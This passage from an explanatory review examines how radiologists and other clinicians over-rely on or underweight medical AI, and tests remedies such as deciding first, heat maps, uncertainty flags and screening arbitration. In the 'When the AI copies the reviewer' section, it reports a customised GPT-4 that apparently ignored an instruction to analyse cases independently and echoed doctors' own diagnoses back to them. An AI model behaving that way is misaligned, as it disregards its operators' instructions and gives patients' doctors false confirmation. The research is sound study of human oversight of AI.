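Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned from experience that the alerts were usually right. They may also have come to defer to the AI, or to worry about being sued if they overruled it and a patient died.

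Either explanation could produce the same fall in the rejection rate. Suppose that 85 of every 100 alerts are right and 15 are wrong, and that radiologists at first reject all 15 wrong ones and 15 right ones. If they learn, they might later reject 12 wrong alerts and no right ones. If they defer more, they might reject six of each. Either way they reject 12%, but in the second case they accept nine wrong alerts, and those patients may receive blood thinners for clots they don't have. Researchers would need to know which alerts were right to tell learning from deference.

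Some of the fall may come from changes in the sample rather than in radiologists' behavior. Five of the eight sites joined between July 2020 and July 2022, so the average for later years covers a different mix of hospitals and people. Radiologists also continued to differ widely. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no alerts, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. A typical radiologist in the sample read only about five of these scans a month and would see perhaps seven alerts a year, so the median is less striking than it sounds.

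Radiologists who inspected the AI's picture for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of its positive findings, compared with about 81% for both those who inspected it least often and those who inspected it most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who inspected it least were ignoring the AI, while those who inspected it most were checking it. If so, two very different habits can produce the same rejection rate.

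Follow-up scans offer a partial check on whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the AI's alert. In 65% of them, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the new scan, and in 31% both did. These results give the radiologists modest support at most. The published percentages and test statistics imply that there were only 26 such patients. Doctors had presumably scanned them again because something still worried them, and a clot on the second scan might have formed after the first.

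The paper's abstract gives more prominence to the opposite disagreement, where the radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. Among those patients who had another scan, both radiologist and AI then found no clot in 54%. The radiologist may still have been right the first time, because patients diagnosed with a clot usually get treatment for it. Even when radiologist and AI had both seen a clot on the first scan, they both saw one on only 36% of the repeat scans. None of these results show whether radiologists' rejections became more accurate between the first year and the second, so they can't distinguish learning from deference.

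### Too much and too little at once

The same reader can both over-rely on an AI and underweight it. For example, a reader who always moved a third of the way from their own judgement towards the AI's would move too far when the AI was wrong and not far enough when it was right. They would therefore seem too trusting in studies that plant wrong advice and too stubborn in studies that use a good AI. Even a small weight on the AI can reverse a decision if the reader was already close to the borderline, as readers often are with faint lesions.

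The studies do give some indication of where each problem appears.

| What the AI does | What readers tend to do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a cancer unmarked | Find fewer of these cancers than they would alone | Ten experienced screeners |
| Raises a false alarm | Follow it if inexperienced, but often not if experienced | Nine readers of brain scans |
| Gives a category that is slightly wrong | Adopt it about a third of the time | Six breast radiologists |
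| Flags a woman whom no radiologist flagged | Recall her less often than on a colleague's flag | Swedish screening panels |
| Confidently rules out a disease | Move towards it, but not far enough | 227 readers of chest X-rays |

Whether readers accept an AI's answer seems to depend on how much experience they have, how sure they already are and what form the advice takes, but no study has varied all of these together. A preference for less work would account for the screeners and the Swedish panels, because an unmarked mammogram requires no further action, whereas a flag means arguing for a recall. It doesn't explain why the chest X-ray readers held back from a confident all-clear, or why inexperienced readers accepted false alarms about aneurysms.

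Telling reviewers to trust an AI system less in general would probably lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones. An organisation therefore needs to measure the two error rates separately, using outputs already known to be right or wrong.

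## Attempts to keep the reviewer's judgement independent (2021 to 2026)

Researchers have tested ways to limit an AI's influence on readers, but few have clearly helped readers catch its errors. The most obvious is to have readers decide before they see the AI's answer, which is also the idea behind the instructions for CAD and the blinding of second readers. Deciding first gave radiologists little protection in the Milan experiment. Researchers have also tested it in other settings, along with changes to what the AI displays.

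### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think about a case before they can accept an AI's answer. A designer can ask for a decision first, delay the AI's answer, or show it only on request. Early experiments with members of the public gave mixed results. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide first, but other research groups found little or no gain in accuracy. Cognitive forcing also tended to take more time and made people less willing to work with the AI.

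In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI estimated the likelihood of each finding and showed a red triangle beside any it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, while the other eight made their own judgements first and could revise them after seeing it.

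The triangle influenced the radiologists who saw it from the start. They reported 20% of the findings that the AI rated just below the cut-off (55 to 59%) and 48% of those just above it (60 to 65%). The radiologists who decided before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. They hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the AI's, so most of their 15-point increase must reflect differences between the images. The triangle's effect on the other group was therefore probably nearer 13 points than 28. The effect was concentrated in findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

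Deciding first kept the radiologists independent, but they also lost most of the AI's help. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was correct on about 94% of all findings, while both groups' final answers were correct on about 90 or 91%. The table shows the share of correct answers for the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree.

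| | Saw the AI's output from the start | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The second row shows the catch rate. With so few radiologists, the 4-point difference could easily be chance. If the differences are real, deciding first raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and few people would use an AI that unreliable. Deciding first suits a reviewer whose main job is to catch errors better, but the radiologists who did so still missed about a third of them.

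Deciding first did not take noticeably longer, but the radiologists who did it found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening an analysis they have just finished. This dislike may also help explain why these radiologists revised their answers much less often than those in Milan, who had a single category to reconsider and received advice one step away from their own choice.

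Heart specialists have shown similar reluctance to accept correct advice, which may be a drawback of having reviewers who are hard to mislead. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Reading alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI had assigned a high probability to every severe case, yet the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly with its help.

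### An AI that got steadily worse

The veterinary AI was about equally reliable throughout. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether deciding first helps people cope with an AI that breaks down. They asked 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its answers so that it was right about 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants, chosen at random, gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

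Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The participants who decided first did no better, getting 52% right in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but individual scores varied so much that a gap of this size could arise by chance. The study is evidence against a large benefit from deciding first, but only weak evidence that deciding first does harm.

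As the AI deteriorated, the initial answers of participants who decided first did not become less accurate, but these participants made mistakes when they revised them. Their confidence in their initial answers still fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

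In the last block the AI was always wrong, so participants had to contradict it to answer correctly, and they did so in 58% of cases. In the first block they contradicted it in at most about 29%. Their rate of disagreement had at least doubled, yet most of them did not notice that anything had changed.

In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and picture of the heartbeat as an extra sign of malfunction, so confusion may partly explain the results. A real AI would also be unlikely to fail so quickly or completely. But the participants' accuracy had already fallen below the unaided level in the second and third blocks, where sound and picture matched.

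### Why a first judgement gives way

A reader who disagrees with an AI knows that one of them is wrong, but often can't tell which. Suppose the reader is right in a share h of cases and the AI in a share a, that there are only two possible answers, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is the one that is right are

a(1 − h) / h(1 − a)

If the reader is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, the odds are 8 to 1 in the AI's favour when they disagree, so changing the answer is sensible. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the reader is right in three out of four disagreements and should keep the original answer. The two situations look the same to the reader. Without feedback, the participants in the heart-sound study had little to go on except the advertised 96%, which favoured the AI.

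The number of disagreements is more informative than any single disagreement. On the same assumptions, the reader and the AI should disagree in 27% of cases when the AI is 96% accurate and in 50% when it is 50% accurate. Ten cases are too few to tell these apart reliably, since an AI working properly would produce five or more disagreements about one time in ten. Over several hundred cases the difference would be obvious. An organisation could therefore record reviewers' first answers and track how often they differ from the AI's, even if no reviewer could say who was right in a given case. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect a malfunction. The method would work badly for rare findings. If 1% of cases are abnormal, an AI that stopped detecting anything would change the rate of disagreement by at most about one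 percentage point.

Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because its agreement reassured them. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the AI's answer is therefore a poor sign of independent judgement.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests another limit to deciding first. It models a person who treats an AI's answer as new evidence although the answer rests partly on what the person already knows, the mistake that radiologists made with chest X-rays. If the overlap is small, the AI helps. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and is better withheld until it improves. If it is large, it is always best for either the person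 or the AI to decide alone. Deciding first changes when the person sees the AI's answer, but both have still examined the same image or recording, so the model gives no reason to expect deciding first to prevent the double counting.

### When the AI copies the reviewer

A language model can read what the reviewer has written, so the reviewer can also influence the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and randomised them to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start or after answering by themselves. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% by themselves and 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the part covering the final diagnosis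 and next steps.

The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% when it had not. The AI's second opinion partly repeated the doctors' own, and they might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

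Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in simulations with 61 published cases and eight models, some of them at several reasoning settings. When given a doctor's notes that left out the correct diagnosis, the models became 5.4 percentage points less likely on average to include it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was smaller when the model reasoned for longer. Notes that included the correct diagnosis raised the average by 20.4 points, though part of that gain came from models repeating the diagnosis they had just read.

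The researchers tried telling three of the models that the doctor was unsure, and this restored the lost accuracy in all three. A simpler precaution is to have the AI answer before it sees anything the reviewer has written. This makes its answer more useful as a check, but does not stop the reviewer from deferring to it afterwards.

### Records and outlines

Readers may also follow an AI because they fear the consequences of contradicting it. If a patient's file shows that the AI flagged a tumour and the radiologist dismissed it, a lawyer can use that record. A group at Rhode Island Hospital tested whether keeping the AI's results on file affects radiologists' judgement. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, four times at least a month apart. They first read the X-rays without AI. For the other three readings, the researchers invented the AI's results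 and made 12 of them wrong. Depending on the reading, they told the radiologists that the hospital would keep the results on file or delete them. In the last reading, a box also outlined each area the AI had supposedly flagged. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had realised that the results did not come from a real AI.

| | Cancers missed (4 films the AI called normal) | False alarms (8 films the AI called abnormal) |
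|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists also judged the same films without any results, and the comparison shows clearly that wrong results misled them. The evidence for the two remedies is much weaker. Five readers and four films make 20 decisions, so the drop in misses from 33.0% to 20.7% with the box amounts to two or three decisions. The drop in false alarms when the results were to be deleted amounts to about two decisions out of 40. Both drops were statistically significant, but the effects of deletion on misses and of the box on false alarms were not.

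The result for the box is also hard to explain. No box appeared on the films where the AI had missed a cancer, so a box could not have pointed the radiologists to the tumour. The CAD experiments gave reason to expect the opposite result, because the absence of marks seemed to reassure readers. The researchers suggest that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the films without boxes. But the reading with boxes always came last, so the radiologists may have improved with practice.

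Deleting the AI's results would have a serious drawback even if it worked, because the hospital could not find out afterwards how often the AI was wrong or how often its radiologists followed it. It might be possible to keep the records for audit and protect radiologists from blame for reasonable disagreements, but the experiment did not test that.

### Explanations

Many people hoped that reviewers could spot a faulty AI if they could see its reasoning. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible. In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of respiratory failure to diagnose. An AI rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians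 also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the AI.

Some of the models were deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient whom some clinicians wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia after seeing such a map. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the AI changed that figure, in percentage points. The value for the biased models with heat maps comes from McKnight's Senior Living.

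| | No explanation | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased models, and even that could be chance. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. They must notice that the highlighted bone is irrelevant, infer that the AI's rating is worthless, and diagnose the patient without it. An irrelevant heat map also doesn't show that the AI's answer is wrong, because an 80-year-old may well have pneumonia. At best it leads the clinician to ignore the AI, which would bring accuracy back to 73%.

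Later research has not much strengthened the case for explanations. In an experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The second increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and some of these measured whether people understood or trusted the explanations. Higher trust doesn't help a reviewer when the AI is wrong, and Amin and colleagues cite research in which explanations may have increased over-reliance.

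### Stated uncertainty

An AI could also flag its unreliable answers. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a system for mammograms that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented at a 2026 radiology congress. The system sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment for the uncertain ones.

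| | Unaided | Ordinary AI | AI with the three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| Cases called normal that were normal | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

These are the largest gains from any remedy here, but they come from a conference presentation, and Bahl called for larger studies. The test was also very unlike screening, since a third of the cases that unaided readers called normal were cancers. The sensitivities match 37, 44 and 57 correct decisions out of 60, so the study may have been very small. Specificity and the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

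The published results also don't show what happened when the AI was wrong. Telling readers to rely on their own judgement in uncertain cases is sensible, because uncertain predictions hurt radiologists' performance in the large chest X-ray experiment even though the AI's probabilities showed that it was unsure. But labelling a negative result reliable gives readers more reason to accept it, including when the AI has missed a cancer. The system could improve overall detection and still make readers less likely to catch the AI's most confident mistakes. A proper test would report how often readers caught the AI's mistakes in each zone.

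### Warnings and training

Warnings are common and easy to give, but none of these experiments compared reviewers who received one with reviewers who did not. Everett and colleagues reminded all their participants that the AI could make mistakes and encouraged them to challenge it. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors consulted the AI, but fell in 12. Nobody knows whether more scores would have fallen without the reminder. Schlicker and colleagues instead advertised the AI as 96% accurate, and they suspect that this figure encouraged participants to doubt themselves.

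The evidence on training is equally indirect. In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts relied less on the AI, but experience made no clear difference in the heart-sound study. Years of practice are also a poor proxy for training in reviewing AI output, which would have to include examples of the AI's errors and feedback on whether the reviewer caught them. Schlicker and colleagues recommend testing the effect of training that spells out the reviewer's role.

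### How well each remedy is supported

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence about them, whether or not that evidence is favourable.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect on catching the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Randomised experiment with 457 clinicians | Little or none |
| Deciding first | Experiments with 48 doctors and students, and with 19 veterinary radiologists | Small at best |
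| Outlining suspicious areas | Five radiologists | Possibly fewer misses |
| Deleting the AI's results | The same five radiologists | Possibly fewer false alarms |
| Marking uncertain answers | One conference presentation | Not reported |
| Hiding the reviewer's answer from the AI | Simulations, and a sample of 58 cases | Not tested |
| Warnings and training | No direct comparison | Unknown |

The case for warnings, training and monitoring the rate of disagreement rests on reasoning alone. Hiding the reviewer's answer from the AI has more support, because researchers have shown that language models copy what they are shown. But they have not yet shown that hiding the answer improves reviewers' decisions.

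Deciding first is probably more useful for producing evidence than for protecting the reviewer's judgement. In the heart-sound study, participants' first answers stayed as accurate as before, but their final answers became less accurate. They had to settle each disagreement themselves, whereas an English screening centre sends disagreements between two readers to arbitration. An organisation could similarly lock the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the AI to another person, but none of these experiments tried this.

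## Screening trials that divide the reading between people and AI (2021 to 2026)

Breast screening programmes have decided in advance which mammograms a person reads and when that person sees the AI's result. Because they already had two readers for each case, a shortage of radiologists and records of the cancers they missed, they could test the new arrangements on real patients and count the interval cancers afterwards.

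### Four designs

All four designs are alternatives to conventional double reading by two people. They differ most in how they handle mammograms that the AI rates as normal, the group that contains any cancers it misses.

| Design | People who read a mammogram the AI rates as normal | When they see the AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| AI sorts cases into one or two human readings | One | Usually while reading |
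| AI replaces the second reader | One | Only if the case goes to arbitration |
| AI clears low-risk cases alone | None | – |
| AI alerts a reader who has called a suspicious case normal | Two | After deciding |

Real programmes often combine these approaches. A German system, for example, uses the alert and also labels low-risk cases as normal before anyone reads them.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in a screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model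 for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, as CAD had done.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading, which implies that nearly nine in ten women in the AI group had a single reader. Radiologists still detected 29% more cancers in that group. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the increase was 20% and could have been due to chance.

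Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
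| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Of these, invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since the upper limit is below 1.20, the trial met its target, and an increase of more than 20% is unlikely.

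The confidence interval runs from a fall of about a third in interval cancers to a rise of 18%, so the result does not establish that AI reduced them. A rise of 18% would mean roughly 32 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Whether that risk is acceptable in return for 44% less reading is a judgement about values and staffing, and choosing the margin already involved making that judgement.

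The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published percentages imply that radiologists detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers were found in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screen. Some would have been larger by then, so finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

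Sensitivity can't distinguish the two possibilities, because the trial calculated it as detected cancers divided by the sum of detected and interval cancers. Detecting an extra cancer raises it, even if that cancer is harmless. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

The radiologists could see the AI's marks while they read, so these results already include any harm the marks did to their judgement. The trial can't show how large that harm was, because it changed the number of readers and the information they had at the same time, and compared only the totals.

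### An alert after a normal reading

The German PRAIM study tested an AI that alerts readers only after they have made a decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Of these, 260,739 had at least one reader who used the AI. If that reader called a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and outlined the suspicious area, and the reader had to keep or change the decision.

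| In the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Reader had called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Reader changed the decision | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

The alert helped detect 204 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, or 12%. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204. That may be slightly too strong, because each woman had a second reader who might have spotted the cancer anyway.

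Readers changed their decision after 48% of the alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists who decided first revised only about 5% of the judgements on which they and the AI disagreed. The German readers may have changed their decisions more often partly because alerts appeared for fewer than 1% of examinations and about one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Early CAD, by comparison, put about two marks on every case. Also, accepting an alert only sent the mammogram to a consensus conference, so a reader did not have to be sure the AI was right. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that readers rejected.

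PRAIM's statistical model estimated 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. But PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see beforehand whether it had labelled the case normal. Some read the "normal" cases with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group.

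The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the estimated gain comes from the adjustment. The 204 cancers found after alerts, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, provide some independent support for a gain. As with CAD, much of the gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, which accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance.

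In Aberdeen, reviewers saw the AI's opinion even later, after two readers and any arbitration had finished. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that the AI flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women whom routine reading had not recalled. Reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine reading. Arbitration had already cleared four of the 11. Most of the extra reviews (63%) took 30 seconds or less. Those quick reviews led to the detection of three of the 11 cancers, but without follow-up it is impossible to know whether they also missed any.

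### How readers can be misled and a programme still gain

The results of MASAI and PRAIM are compatible with the experiment by Taib and colleagues if the AI misses few cancers. They seem to contradict it because experienced readers in that experiment found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed.

Taib and colleagues measured a fall in readers' detection of cancers that the AI missed, from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 women have a cancer visible on their mammogram, and that the AI marks 900 of these cancers and misses 100. Without AI, readers find 75% of the cancers it would have marked and 71% of those it would have missed. With AI, they find 85% of the marked cancers and 39% of the missed ones.

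| | Cancers the AI marks | Cancers the AI misses | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Found without AI | 675 | 71 | 746 |
| Found with AI | 765 | 39 | 804 |

The programme finds 58 more cancers, but its readers now catch little more than half as many of the cancers the AI misses as they would have caught without AI.

The outcome depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the cases Taib and colleagues chose, the AI missed 35% of the cancers. If it misses 350 of the 1,000 cancers in this example and readers behave as before, they find 689 cancers with AI, compared with 736 without it. The two totals are equal when the AI misses about 24% of the cancers. An experiment that deliberately includes many AI errors can therefore show a net loss even though the same reader behaviour produces a net gain in a screening programme.

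*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* fits this account. It tested radiologists on 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The AI alone missed 31% of the cancers. With the AI's help, readers' sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%, while their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. But the AI may simply have made them less willing to call any case cancer, and the same could have happened in the experiment by Taib and colleagues.

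PRAIM's results suggest the same trade-off in real screening. Radiologists using the AI found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations it had labelled normal. Radiologists in the comparison group, who did not see the label as they read, found 25 among 107,164 such examinations. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so the label may have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, compared with the 204 they found after alerts.

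The difference of 16 is of borderline statistical significance, and the radiologists' choice of software may have affected it. Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on labelled cases, compared with 30 on cases that had neither a label nor an alert. Some of that time saving is reasonable, because the labelled cases were easier. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may even help here, because the label can discourage needless recalls. But the label could also discourage a reader from recalling a woman whose cancer the AI had missed.

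### Arbitration of cases that only the AI flagged

When AI replaces a second reader, its flags help only if the people who settle disagreements act on them. The Swedish panels that often dismissed AI flags were part of ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women screened between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram separately, and any of the three could send it to a consensus discussion. One radiologist plus the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

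*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports that the panels recalled 86 of the 1,886 women whom only the AI had flagged and found 19 cancers among them. They recalled 263 of the 1,858 women whom only one radiologist had flagged and found nine cancers.

The contrast was greater when two of the three readers had flagged the same woman. The panels recalled 360 of 629 women (57.2%) and found 9 cancers when both readers were radiologists, but recalled 244 of 632 (38.6%) and found 61 when one was the AI. Agreement between two radiologists was fairly weak evidence of cancer when the AI disagreed with them, likely because radiologists' errors are correlated. A harmless shadow that looks suspicious to one radiologist will often look suspicious to another.

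The panels may have distrusted the AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes Dembrower and colleagues acknowledging another explanation, that the cancers only an AI flags may show signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

A British study tracked what later happened to women whom arbitrators decided not to recall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from two London centres, replaced the second reader's opinion with that of Google's AI, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. Some of the researchers worked for Google. The team had 39 months of follow-up on the 45,602 women, so it could count interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen.

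| Share of cancers flagged | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, a person and the AI together had flagged twice as many of the future interval cancers as two people had. Arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage. The final cancer detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 with AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* had tested the same AI on mammograms from five British services, and its simulation of replacing the second reader produced 17.7% more detections. The two figures come from different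 women, but the contrast suggests that simulations can overstate the benefit of AI when no real person has to accept its flags.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it and on 2,307 who did not, so about 96% of their dismissals were right. They judged faint signs harshly whether the AI or a person had flagged them, so prejudice against the AI does not fully explain their decisions. The percentages for interval cancers come from 32 dismissed out of 44 with the AI and 13 out of 21 with two human readers, which is not a large difference for such small numbers.

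Warren and colleagues also checked where the AI had marked the mammograms of 84 of the 93 women. In 36, it had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked there and saw nothing had good reason to dismiss the flag. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still overruled it. They often had earlier mammograms to compare, which the AI did not use. Seeing no change may have reassured them. In Aberdeen, lack of change since an earlier mammogram was the reason for 54% of dismissals.

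Arbitration also takes up some of the time that AI saves. At one London centre, the share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time there would still fall by 36%, assuming that arbitrating a case takes five times as long as reading it once.

Programmes could respond by changing how they handle AI flags. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, includes a workflow in which women in the top 1% of AI risk were recalled unless the radiologist saw an obvious false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the radiologist who wants to dismiss the flag. Programmes could also obtain new evidence instead of asking people to look at the same image again. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on women with normal mammograms whom AI rated as high risk.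 The rate of what the researchers called "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high among those who had an additional MRI scan.

### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued in a July 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should mostly stop working on the same task. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their reasoning, which is that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves, so they sometimes ignore good advice or follow bad advice. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports their argument, because its results favoured sending most cases to either the radiologist or the AI.

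Rajpurkar and Topol propose three arrangements, which a hospital could mix:

- The AI does the first part of the work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist interprets the images first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the remainder.

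The first two arrangements separate the tasks, but one party still relies on the other's work. A radiologist who starts from an AI's summary can be misled by an omission in it, and somebody has to check the drafted report. The third is the only arrangement that removes the reviewer from some cases, and the only one for which screening provides direct evidence.

In a prospective study of 31,301 women, AI cleared about two-thirds of the mammograms and radiologists read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection and recalls each rose by about 15%. Leaving mammograms unread cannot increase detection, so the gain must have come from the AI's help with the ones radiologists read.

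PRAIM gives an idea of how much people add by reading the cases an AI considers normal. Two readers checked each of the 154,891 examinations labelled normal. These roughly 310,000 readings found 20 cancers, or one for every 15,500 readings. Second readers in England found one extra cancer for about every 1,280 readings. The German readings also led to 1,905 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the cases labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls 15% lower.

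### The case for a person on every image

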